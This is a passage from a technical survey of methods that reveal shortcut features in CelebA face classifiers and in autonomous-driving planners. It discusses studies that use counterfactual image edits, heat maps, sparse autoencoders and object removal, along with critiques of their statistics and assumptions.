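Unusual combinations are also difficult for recent image editors. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes an attempt to create pictures that contradict models' training priors, such as animals in the wrong colour or with the wrong number of legs. The researchers rejected many of the results. They consider this consistent with a bias towards familiar attributes, though they also rejected pictures for being ambiguous or of poor quality.

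One safeguard is to restrict the edit to part of the image. For faces, Zablocki and colleagues used a detector to find the relevant region and had the editor repaint only that. This protects the background and most of the face, but the editor can still add wrinkles around the eyes when it adds glasses. Restricting the edit also doesn't work for properties of the whole image, such as lighting, so for those they used an editor that can change the entire image.

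Researchers can also check each edit afterwards. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) does this for images edited with current tools such as FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. A detector and a segmentation model outline the region that should change. Software then aligns the original and edited images, so that a slight shift of the whole picture doesn't count as a change, and measures the percentage of changed pixels inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if enough has changed inside and little has changed outside.

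Such a check would catch an editor that darkened the whole street while adding a car. It would miss the wrinkles next to the glasses if they fell inside the outline, and it might reject a good edit that also removed the car's shadow. GIFT's question-answering model could help catch the wrinkles by checking whether the edit had also changed other concepts on the list, such as "wrinkles around the eyes".

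Researchers can avoid the editor by changing the real scene, for example by photographing the same person with and without glasses. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (2026) includes a study of CLIP with similar real-life interventions. Photographs taken this way can still differ in pose or lighting, and the method can't remove a car from a street scene that has already been filmed.

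## What face classifiers trained on CelebA rely on

CelebA labels 40 attributes in every photograph, so researchers can introduce a correlation between any two of them and check whether a method finds it. They can also train a classifier in the ordinary way and look for unintended shortcuts.

### A planted link between smiling and gender

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) trained two classifiers to recognise smiles. One learned from images in which the men smiled and the women didn't, and the other from images without this link. The paper then tested whether counterfactual images would reveal the difference.

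Their method, DiVE, searches through a generative model, as STEEX does, but looks for several different edits at once. An encoder turns a face into a code *z* of 128 numbers, and its training encourages each number to control a separate property of the face. DiVE looks for *n* changes to the code, ε₁ to ε<sub>n</sub>, that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{decision}}(\varepsilon_i) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{dist}}(\varepsilon_i) + \alpha \sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \cos^2(\varepsilon_i, \varepsilon_j)}$$

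The last term is zero when all the changes point in unrelated directions, so it discourages *n* versions of the same edit. Without it, every edit might widen the mouth, which changes a smile classifier's prediction but reveals nothing unexpected.

The researchers then ran a separate gender classifier on each edited face and counted how often an edit that changed the smile prediction also changed the person's apparent gender. They compared DiVE with two earlier methods, Progressive Exaggeration (PE) and an improved version of xGEM.

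| Smile classifier and direction of the edit | PE | xGEM+ | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted link, towards "smiling" | 12% | 29% | 22% |
| Planted link, towards "not smiling" | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| No planted link, towards "smiling" | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| No planted link, towards "not smiling" | 8% | 15% | 7% |

All three methods changed gender more often for the classifier with the planted link, although for PE the difference was small in one direction. With the link, xGEM+ changed gender most often in edits towards "smiling", but it also did so most often without the link, and its images differed more from the originals. DiVE did not change gender in 64% to 78% of its edits even with the planted link, so a person who looked at only one or two of them could easily have missed the link.

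Rodríguez and colleagues compare these rates with the gap in the biased classifier's accuracy between men and women, which they call the ground truth. The gap was 75 percentage points for "smiling" and 67 for "not smiling", far above any rate in the table. But the rates need not match the gap, because a classifier can depend heavily on gender and still change its answer when an edit widens the smile. DiVE's 22% therefore doesn't mean that DiVE detected less than a third of the bias.

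### Glasses, wrinkles and age

The most detailed evidence on shortcuts that arise in ordinary training concerns age. Zablocki and colleagues ran GIFT on a DenseNet-121, a common image network, trained to classify CelebA faces as "old" or "young". GIFT produced candidate concepts associated with "old", and the researchers measured the effect of adding or removing each one that passed the correlation filter. They then combined the concepts whose PNS was at least 5%.

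| Concept | PNS | CaCE | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 16.0% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Forehead wrinkles | 7.0% | 6.5% | 26.4% |
| Eye wrinkles | 7.0% | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| Receding hairline | 5.0% | 2.0% | 29.9% |
| Drooping eyelids | 4.0% | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.5% | 3.0% | 28.1% |
| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and eye wrinkles | 28.9% | 26.8% | 65.6% |
| Glasses and forehead wrinkles | 27.6% | 24.1% | 59.6% |
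| Glasses, hairline and forehead wrinkles | 27.1% | 26.0% | 78.2% |
| Glasses and hairline | 25.4% | 24.6% | 61.4% |
| Glasses and eye wrinkles | 23.6% | 21.7% | 60.4% |
| Hairline and forehead wrinkles | 8.2% | 8.2% | 47.8% |

Glasses had the largest effect of any single concept, although their correlation with the classifier's answer was the second weakest of the six. The scores for single concepts come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test images. If so, glasses determined the answer for about 32 faces and forehead wrinkles for 14. That difference is probably real, but the differences among the wrinkle concepts could easily be due to chance.

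The gap between PNS and CaCE shows that the classifier labelled 4.5% of the faces "young" with glasses and "old" without them, perhaps because the frames hid wrinkles. It therefore does not simply treat glasses as a sign of old age.

A receding hairline had the strongest correlation with the answer but a PNS of only 5%. An invented classifier shows how a concept can matter and still have a low PNS. It gives a face one point each for glasses, forehead wrinkles and grey hair, and answers "old" at two points or more. Half of the faces have all three features and the other half have none. You can then tell from the answer exactly which faces have glasses, so DI is 100%. But removing the glasses from an old face leaves two points, and adding them to a young face gives it only one. Neither change affects the answer, so the PNS of glasses is zero, even though changing any two features together would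 change every answer.

The hairline's low score could have other explanations. The classifier may ignore hairlines and use something that tends to accompany them, such as grey hair. The editor may also have failed to alter the hairline convincingly. PNS alone can't distinguish these cases from the one in the example.

Zablocki and colleagues conclude from the low scores that the classifier is fairly robust and doesn't depend too much on any single attribute except glasses. They regard the higher scores for combinations as progress in understanding the classifier. This is reasonable, but the combinations provide little evidence that the concepts work together as in the invented example. Glasses, forehead wrinkles and eye wrinkles score 16%, 7% and 7% separately, a total of 30%, and 28.9% when combined. Some pairs exceed the sum of their parts by more than four points, but with about 200 images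 this could be chance. Even with the best combination, the edits didn't produce the expected change for about 70% of faces.

The effect of glasses probably comes from the training data, since glasses and the label "old" have a correlation above 0.2 in CelebA. Part of it may also come from annotators who tended to judge people in glasses as older than they were, in which case a classifier that does the same is reproducing its labels correctly.

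DiVE offers another view of age classifiers. Rodríguez and colleagues looked for edits that changed the answer of a "young" classifier while leaving the person's age alone, according to a second network. Such an edit must have changed something irrelevant to age. To find more of them, they measured how strongly each number in the code influences the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix:

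$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_z \ln p(y \mid z)\ \nabla_z \ln p(y \mid z)^{\top}\big]$$

The diagonal of *F* gives the influence of each number alone, and the other entries show which numbers affect the answer together. The best version of DiVE uses these entries to group the numbers and changes a different group in each edit, so that the many numbers that control wrinkles, for example, don't change every time. Age stayed the same in 51% of its edits, compared with 19% for xGEM+ and 5% for PE.

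Human judges found a much smaller difference. Twenty people looked at faces edited for classifiers of many CelebA attributes and judged whether the relevant attribute was present. They judged that 41.9% of the edits from DiVE's best version changed the classifier's output but not the attribute, compared with 38.4% for xGEM+. The second network's outputs correlated only weakly with their judgements, at 0.17 to 0.37 depending on the method, so the large advantage on age may partly reflect that network's errors. A person also has to work out what each edit changed.

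### Skin tone and "attractive"

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) tested whether a classifier of CelebA's "attractive" label depends on skin tone and hair colour. They chose the edits in advance instead of searching for edits that would change the classifier's prediction. Their method needs a person to draw a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others. An encoder turns the photograph and its labels into a code. The user then changes a label such as "pale skin", the graph updates any labels that depend on it, and a generator produces the new face from the code and the updated labels.

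The generator cannot reproduce a photograph perfectly. The researchers therefore compared each edited face with a version that the same generator had rebuilt without any edit, so that errors in rebuilding would not count as effects of skin tone. They sampled 10,000 test images and, for each edit, left out the faces that already had the attribute. Their measure of bias is

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{not attractive} \to \text{attractive}) - P(\text{attractive} \to \text{not attractive})$$

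This is the causal concept effect of adding an attribute, measured only on faces that lack it.

| Edit | Answers that changed | Share of these that became "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
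| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Fringe ("bangs") | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Higher brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |

Hair colour alone had little net effect. Adding pale skin raised the bias by 0.14 for black hair, 0.12 for brown and 0.09 for blond. The figures for blond hair with pale skin are less certain because the study's text and table give opposite directions. Brightening the whole photograph is a useful control because pale skin also makes a picture lighter. This edit changed more answers than any other, but equally often in both directions, so lightness in general doesn't explain the result.

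Dash and colleagues also ranked single attributes by their effect on the classifier. Pale skin pushed its predictions most strongly towards "attractive", and baldness most strongly towards "not attractive". The main uncertainty is whether the generator changed only skin tone. People could not tell the edited faces from the reconstructed ones, which suggests the edits looked realistic but doesn't show that they left everything else unchanged. If "pale skin" goes with make-up in CelebA, the generator may have added make-up too. The researchers describe their method as an early prototype, unsuitable for deployment.

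### Make-up, smiling and gender

Several studies suggest that these classifiers use make-up as a cue. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019), a smile classifier trained on CelebA was about equally accurate for faces with and without heavy make-up (90.2% and 88.7%), but it made different kinds of mistakes. It wrongly detected a smile in 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without. It missed 4.1% of smiles on faces with heavy make-up and 9.8% of smiles on faces without it.

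The classifier therefore leaned towards "smiling" when a face had make-up. The same pattern appears for lipstick and for faces without the label "male", and these attributes overlap so much in CelebA that error rates can't show which one matters. To separate them, Denton and colleagues edited faces one attribute at a time. For each attribute, they found a direction *d<sub>a</sub>* in the space of the generator's codes, much as TCAV finds a concept vector in a network's activations. Moving a code *z* in that direction adds the attribute. With *G* for the generator and *f* for the smile classifier's score, the sensitivity to an attribute is the average change:

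$$S = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z + d_a)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

The researchers balanced the example faces for smiling and for "male", so that the directions would not just encode those attributes. Edits to youth, blond hair, stubble and heavy make-up changed some of the classifier's answers, even though the researchers saw almost no difference in the mouths. The effects were larger on faces that the classifier had classified with low confidence before the edits. But the direction for heavy make-up sometimes altered hair length or added or removed a beard, so the classifier may have been responding to those changes.

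Lipstick is also a cue for gender. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, combine heat maps from many photographs into one summary of where a classifier looks for evidence. They divide each face into 19 regions and accessories, such as lips, hair and eyeglasses. The score of a region *r* is the average heat inside it:

$$\text{IoR}_r = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i \frac{\sum_p G_i(p)\, M_{i,r}(p)}{\sum_p M_{i,r}(p)}$$

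Here *G<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) is the heat at pixel *p* of image *i*, *M<sub>i,r</sub>*(*p*) is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and *N<sub>r</sub>* is the number of images that contain the region. FaceX also shows the image patches with the most heat in each region, which gives some idea of what the classifier responds to there.

In a gender classifier trained on CelebA without any planted link, the lips ranked first. In a gender classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset balanced by gender and race, the lips ranked only 13th on the same test faces. Lipstick is a more likely explanation for this difference than lip shape, because if lip shape helped to identify gender, it should have helped both classifiers.

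Sarridis and colleagues also deliberately introduced shortcuts by selecting training images in which an attribute coincided with gender or age 99% of the time. They then checked how high the region corresponding to that attribute ranked.

| Planted attribute | Rank in the gender classifier | Rank in the age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 1 | 1 |
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond hair | 3 | 2 |
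| Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

Some of these successes for gender are weak evidence for FaceX. In the ordinary gender classifier, lips already ranked 1st, necklaces 3rd and earrings 6th, so their ranks hardly changed when the link was planted. Hair is stronger evidence because it rose from 18th to 3rd. The low rank of eyeglasses may be a failure of FaceX, which highlighted the eyes, eyebrows and nose instead. The low rank may also be correct, since a network doesn't have to use a planted shortcut, and this one had only 3,114 positive training images.

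Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, approached lipstick from the other side, by asking whether a classifier of lipstick uses gender. They compared the heat maps of two attributes on the same face. After scaling each map *M* so that its values add up to 1, they calculated the overlap:

$$B(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_p M_1(p)\, M_2(p)}{\sum_p \left(\frac{M_1(p) + M_2(p)}{2}\right)^2}$$

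The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Of CelebA's 39 other attributes, lipstick had the map that overlapped most with the one for "male", at 0.94. The lipstick map covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. FaceX and Attention-IoU both indicate that these networks treat lipstick and gender as largely interchangeable. However, both depend on the same type of heat map, and neither study tested whether adding lipstick to a face changed the network's prediction.

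Overlap between maps can be misleading. The eyeglasses map overlapped with the "male" map by 0.86, although the correlation between the two predictions was only 0.26. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the maps overlapped simply because both attributes involve the area around the eyes. To test this, they trained separate networks on faces with and without glasses. When glasses covered the eyes, the "male" classifier relied mainly on the mouth, so the two attributes probably depended on different features in the same place. GIFT avoids this problem because it edits the glasses directly.

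The overlap between the moustache and "male" maps was 0.94 among faces not labelled "male", compared with 0.82 to 0.84 among those labelled "male". The network apparently rules out a moustache on a woman by detecting that the face is a woman's, but needs more detail from the face itself when it is a man's.

Serianni and colleagues also compared blond hair with wavy hair. Both correlate similarly with "male", but the map for blond hair overlapped more with the "male" map (0.72 against 0.65), mainly because of the area around the eyes. They then retrained the networks on subsets of images with stronger or weaker correlations between hair and gender. The overlap for wavy hair changed with the correlation, but the overlap for blond hair stayed the same. The researchers suggest that an unlabelled attribute connects blond hair with gender.

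A simpler explanation is eyebrow colour. Blond people often have light eyebrows, so a network can reasonably use eyebrows to recognise blond hair, and predictions of "male" rely on the same area. Sarridis and colleagues make this connection when eyebrows rank highly in their classifier with planted blond hair. If it also applies here, some of the overlap isn't a gender bias. Covering or recolouring the eyebrows would test this.

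### Correlations that a classifier ignores or creates

A strong correlation between labels doesn't guarantee that a classifier learns a shortcut. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, tested this by editing a face to change one classifier's score, then running other classifiers on the edited face. If an edit that lowers the "pointy nose" score also lowers the "smiling" score, it must have removed something that both classifiers use.

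The edit starts from the face's code *z*₀ and moves against the gradient of the base classifier *f<sub>b</sub>*, with *D* for the decoder that turns codes into pictures:

$$z_\lambda = z_0 - \lambda\, \frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

The step λ grows until the base classifier's score has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise. The effect on another classifier *f*₁ is the relative change:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b}$$

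Here Δ*f* is a classifier's score for the edited face minus its score for the face rebuilt without an edit. If the score for "pointy nose" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the score for "smiling" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the relative change is −0.3 / −0.6 = 0.5. A value near 0 means the edit hardly changed the other classifier's score, and a negative value means it rose.

Cohen and colleagues averaged this over 400 images per class. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but editing one hardly affected the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were weakly correlated in the labels but had a high relative change. They conclude that the classifier ignored the correlation between "male" and "big nose" and created the one between "pointy nose" and "smiling" itself. This result and GIFT's result for hairlines are good reasons not to infer from a correlation between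 two attributes that the classifier relies on one to predict the other.

The second conclusion is less secure. Smiling changes the shape of the nose, so the two classifiers may legitimately share some evidence. The decoder may also have altered the mouth while changing the nose. Finally, the 40 classifiers share every layer except the last, so they are more likely to use the same features than separately trained networks are.

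To test their method, Cohen and colleagues built a smile classifier with a known fault by adding 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows. In their example, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the edited face visibly lost its arched eyebrows. The method can therefore detect a strong, deliberately added dependence, but a shortcut learned in training may be much less distinct.

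### Problems with the labels and the faces

All these studies use CelebA's labels, which Wu and colleagues found to be far less reliable for "young" and "attractive" than for "eyeglasses". There is no correct answer for "attractive", so it isn't clear which features are spurious. A classifier that favours pale skin may have learned the annotators' taste accurately. The result is still objectionable, but the fault lies in the labels as much as in the network.

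Most of the attributes are also matters of degree. Denton and colleagues regard only hats, earrings, necklaces and neckties as clear yes-or-no properties. Hair colour, age and nose size vary continuously, and the annotators decided where to draw the line. Inconsistent labels can affect an explanation as well as a classifier. Serianni and colleagues' network was much less precise for wavy hair than for blond hair, and they suggest poor labels may have made its heat maps less useful.

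CelebA's "male" label has only two values, and Serianni and colleagues note that nobody knows what standard the dataset's creators used to assign it. Denton and colleagues chose not to edit this attribute because doing so would change several features that people associate with gender at once, and because celebrities display a narrow range of gender expression. Such an edit could show that these features together affect the classifier, but not whether it used lipstick, hair length or jaw shape.

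Some correlations are also stronger in celebrity photographs. Actresses at public events wear lipstick more often than women in general, so lipstick would be less useful to a gender classifier trained on passport photographs. The findings therefore apply to networks trained on CelebA, and anyone who uses different photographs has to repeat the tests.

The hardest problem is separately editing attributes that occur together in the photographs. Denton and colleagues propose showing people each pair of images and asking whether anything besides the intended attribute has changed. They had checked their own images by eye but had not yet run such a study.

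## What driving models rely on

Driving models can learn shortcuts for the same reasons as face classifiers, but a street contains many more objects that could be responsible. Zemni and colleagues therefore tested OCTET, their method for moving and restyling objects in street scenes, on a classifier with a shortcut they had planted. The classifier predicted from a BDD-OIA image whether the car could turn right, and they had trained it to also answer "cannot" when there were vehicles on the left, although cars waiting in the left lane don't prevent a right turn.

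### Whether people notice the left-lane shortcut

The researchers randomly split 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning into two groups of 20. In an online form, everyone first saw 16 street images with the classifier's answer to each. One group, but not the control group, also saw a counterfactual image from OCTET for every answer. Both groups then looked at 12 new images without counterfactuals and guessed the classifier's answers.

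The participants didn't know that the classifier was wrong about half of the images. Someone who judged every scene perfectly would therefore have predicted only half of the classifier's answers. The control group predicted 52.5% correctly, while the group with counterfactuals predicted 70% (p = 0.0028).

In the open questions at the end of the form, participants guessed the classifier's answer for one more image and explained their choice. They then described any particular behaviour, problem or unexpected behaviour they had noticed in the classifier. Zemni and colleagues counted a participant as having found the shortcut if the word "left" appeared in these answers. Thirteen of the 20 people who had seen counterfactuals (65%) used the word, and nobody in the control group did. The control group wrote mostly about cars on the right, the distance to the car in front and the lines on the road,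 all of which a driver would consider.

Counting a single word is a lenient measure. One participant listed vehicles "on the right or on the left" among the influences on the classifier but then named a different problem. Others understood the fault very well. One asked whether the researchers had randomly mirrored training images without changing the labels, which would cause this fault. With only 20 people in the group, the true success rate could be from about 43% to 82%, but a difference of 13 to 0 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

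The study compared counterfactuals with no explanation, so it doesn't show that they work better than heat maps. OCTET was also well suited to revealing this fault because, unlike STEEX, it can put a car in an empty left lane.

Seven people missed the shortcut even when looking at the counterfactuals. This is a reason for caution about automated tests like the one on smiling and gender, because people can miss a link that is present in the edited images.

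### GIFT on the same classifier

GIFT leaves less of this work to people, because language models describe the edits and look for a pattern. Zablocki and colleagues ran it on the left-lane classifier with about 150 of OCTET's image pairs. Three of the proposed reasons for "cannot turn right" had strong effects:

| Proposed reason | PNS | CaCE |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 53% | 51% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 47% | 45% |
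| Dense traffic close to the car | 29% | 27% |

These effects are much larger than the effect of glasses in the age classifier. PNS and CaCE differ by two points in each row, so the traffic moved the prediction towards "can turn right" in only about 2% of images.

The planted shortcut had the second-highest score, behind a reason that sounds sensible. A high score means that the classifier depends on a concept, and a good classifier should depend heavily on some concepts. A person has to know something about traffic to recognise the left-lane rule as a fault. Even then, the judgement depends on the scene, because a car approaching from the left on a crossing road is a valid reason to wait before turning right.

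The three concepts also overlap. An image editor that adds dense traffic to a street will often put some of it in the left lane, so the planted shortcut may account for part of the 53%. Adding cars only to the right lane and comparing the result with the figure for the left lane would help separate the effect of dense traffic from that of the shortcut.

Zablocki and colleagues also prompted a language model to list the classifier's possible biases without giving it any image pairs. The prompt specified only that the classifier predicted whether a vehicle could turn right. The model listed 15 possibilities, including the weather, traffic lights, bicycle lanes and the day of the week, but not vehicles on the left. Nothing in the prompt distinguished this classifier from others with the same task, so the model could only list faults that driving classifiers might have in general. A shortcut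 based on vehicles on the left is an unlikely guess because it makes no sense as a driving rule. A longer list from a newer model might include it, and GIFT's tests could then confirm it.

### Features inside end-to-end planners

The BDD-OIA classifier makes a yes-or-no prediction about one image. An end-to-end planner has a harder task, since it maps camera images and the vehicle's own state, such as its speed, directly to a planned path. Older driving systems detected objects, predicted their movements and planned a path in separate modules that engineers could test individually. An end-to-end planner has no such clear boundaries between these steps.

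*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine two of these planners, GTRS and iPad. Both score many candidate paths and choose the best one. GTRS predicts several scores for each path, including progress, collision risk and compliance with traffic lights. The researchers attached the autoencoder just before the scoring step, where a single list of activations summarises the scene for each path. The version they chose for GTRS had 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

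To work out what the features represent, they looked at the scenes that activated each one most and grouped features that tended to be active together. Several features responded to a car ahead, with differences according to its distance, type and colour. The researchers then measured how much each feature affects each score by replacing the feature's value with its average:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big|f_h(z) - f_h(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)})\big|\Big]$$

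Here *z* is the list of feature values for a candidate path, *f_h* is the planner's score of type *h*, and *z*<sup>(i←z̄ᵢ)</sup> is the same list with feature *i* set to its average. The formula measures reliance because it compares the planner's scores before and after changing a feature. Because it uses absolute values, it gives the size of the effect but not its direction.

The car-ahead features influenced every score. This is appropriate for progress and collisions, and their influence on the collision scores was stronger for candidate paths likely to hit the car ahead. Their influence on the traffic-light score is more suspicious. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute it to the recorded drives, in which a car close ahead often coincides with a junction or a traffic light. The planner would then be judging whether a path obeys the light partly from the car ahead.

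This is plausible, but the measurement used only the ten scenes that activated each feature most, and the correlation may be harmless. A path that stays behind a stopped car cannot cross the stop line, so the planner would have good reason to expect that path to obey the light. A scene in which the car ahead runs a red light would show which explanation is right. If the planner still gave a high traffic-light score to a path that followed the car, the correlation would be a dangerous shortcut.

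The researchers also found that iPad ignores the rear camera. Removing its image did not change the autoencoder's features, and the planner's output had no measurable gradient with respect to it. The researchers suggest that iPad could do well on its training data without the rear view, and that other planners trained on the same data may behave similarly. This is the reverse of a shortcut, because the model ignores information it should use, such as what is behind the car during a lane change. A method that only ranks the concepts a model uses would not reveal this problem.

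Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three features in GTRS by setting them to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 because they correlated closely with it. They then evaluated the chosen paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives:

| Score (higher is better) | All features on | Three features off | Change |
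|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the gain over the original planner is about 0.07 rather than 0.096. That is still considerable for a change that required no retraining.

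The planner made less progress, which may explain some of the improvement, because a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. Switching off three other influential features would show whether almost any interference has this effect. The researchers also chose the features for their influence on the scores, not for a recognisable meaning, so the experiment improved the planner without identifying a shortcut that a person could name. It doesn't help much with the traffic-light question either, because the traffic-light score was already almost perfect.

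### Removing objects from the street

*What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) removed objects from images to test which ones mattered to a planner. Switching off a feature inside the planner doesn't reveal which objects mattered. The planner was Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that combines a language model with a component that generates paths. The images came from nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore.

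The researchers took one front-camera image from each of 210 scenes, choosing the moment with the most visible objects. They removed each detected object in turn and had an image editor fill in the background, which gave 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They call this collection Counter-nuScenes. Alpamayo 1 generates several random paths for each image, so the researchers averaged these and measured how far the average path moved:

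$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|\bar{p}_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{original}}\big\|_2$$

AD stands for average deviation, *p̄_t* is the position on the average path at time step *t*, and *T* is the number of steps.

| Removed object | Number | Average deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 3.9 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 2.0 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 3.5 m |
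| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 4.5 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 5.3 m |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 1.9 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 7.8 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m | 1.9 m |

Many of these results are reassuring. Traffic lights had a greater effect than cars on average, although they fill little of the image. Removing a red light moved the planner's path by an average of 0.76 m, compared with 0.23 m for a green one, but the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 lights. The low average for cars is unsurprising because many cars in crowded scenes have no bearing on the path.

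Reliance on fire hydrants is harder to justify, and the rankings within individual scenes were sometimes stranger. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect of any object. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

The rankings are noisy, so these results may not all be shortcuts. Panda and colleagues ran the experiment three times with different random seeds. Only 39.7% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there, and only 14.6% kept their exact rank. With about 15 objects per scene, random rankings would keep an object in the top three about a fifth of the time from one run to the next, and less often across all three. The rankings therefore contain real information, but a single odd result such as the tennis racket could easily be an accident. Running the model several times on the same unedited image would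 show how much the path varies by chance.

The set-up also made the model's task unusually hard, because the researchers gave it a single still image from the front camera and blanked out the other cameras. A still image often doesn't show whether a pedestrian is stepping into the road or leaving it, so the model had little chance of ranking the two pedestrians correctly.

High rankings for large objects are also hard to interpret. The objects that ranked first covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for those that ranked second. A bus may affect the planner more because it is large and blocks the way. But when the bus is removed, the editor also has to generate the street behind it, and the planner may respond to something in the generated area.

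Panda and colleagues also compared each path with the one the human driver took. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human's in 49.3% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the most safety-critical objects. However, random variation alone would improve the match about half the time, so the figure is weak evidence about the model.

Alpamayo 1's language model passes a summary of the scene to the component that generates the path. The researchers compared internal activations and found that for about 17% of the removals, this summary changed less than usual while the accuracy of the path changed more than usual. They infer that some influence on the path bypasses the summary, although random sampling of the paths could also produce some of these cases. If they are right, a concept-based method that attaches an autoencoder to the summary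 would miss that influence.

### Comparing reliance with physical relevance

Panda and colleagues relied on human judgement to decide which objects were irrelevant. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate relevance from the positions and movements of objects, then look for objects that influence a planner more than their calculated relevance justifies. They call this an audit, and it requires no retraining.

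They applied it to SparseDrive, a planner that represents every detected object by its own set of activations. For each object *i*, the audit sets these activations to zero, recomputes the path and measures how much it changed. Dividing by the largest change in the scene gives the object's influence *I_i*, between 0 and 1. The physical relevance of the object is

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

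Here *c_i* is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and *π_i* is how far the object, or its predicted movement, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency *τ_i* rises towards 1 as the time to a collision shrinks, and *ω_i* is a weight that favours pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The audit combines influence and relevance into

$$\text{score}_i = I_i\,(1 - \rho_i)$$

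and sets the score to zero if the relevance is at least 0.6. It flags objects with a score above 0.5. If a car parked well off the road has an influence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.05, its score is 0.86 and the audit flags it. A car directly ahead may have an influence of 1, but with a relevance of 0.8 its score is zero. The full formula also raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, but this has no effect when the audit sees each scene only once.

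The researchers first tested the audit on 400 simulated scenes, using a simple planner with two planted shortcuts. It braked for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. The audit found 89% of the objects that the planner wrongly relied on, and 95% of its flags were correct. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92%, but only 34% of those flags were correct, because the planner also rightly relied on vehicles in its way. The test favours the audit because the planted objects were stationary and almost always beside the road, which is how the formula defines irrelevance.

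On 81 real nuScenes images, a relevant object changed the SparseDrive planner's path 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one on average (a relative change of 0.046 against 0.005). But the most influential irrelevant object in each image changed the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant object. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner mostly relies on relevant objects but occasionally relies heavily on an irrelevant one.

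The second part of this conclusion compares a maximum with an average. Each image had about 50 candidate objects, most of them irrelevant according to the formula, so the most influential one will usually score well above the average. Setting an object's activations to zero may also disturb the planner in a way that the object's absence from the scene would not.

More importantly, the formula defines relevance more narrowly than a good driver would. A child standing still on the pavement is outside the corridor and has no predicted collision, so the child's relevance is close to zero. A planner that slowed down would be driving well, but the audit could flag the child as a false influence. It could also flag a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, because low detection confidence lowers the relevance. A flag is therefore a reason for someone to look at the scene, but it doesn't prove that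 the planner used a shortcut.

### Why driving is harder to explain than faces

A street often contains several objects that are each enough to justify the same decision. Panda and colleagues give the example of a person on a crossing and two red lights, each of which means that the car should stop. If a planner stops for any one of them, removing a single object leaves two others that still make the car stop. Each object then appears to have no effect, although removing all three would make the car drive on. The invented age classifier had a similar problem with only three attributes, whereas a street with 15 objects has 32,767 possible combinations to remove.

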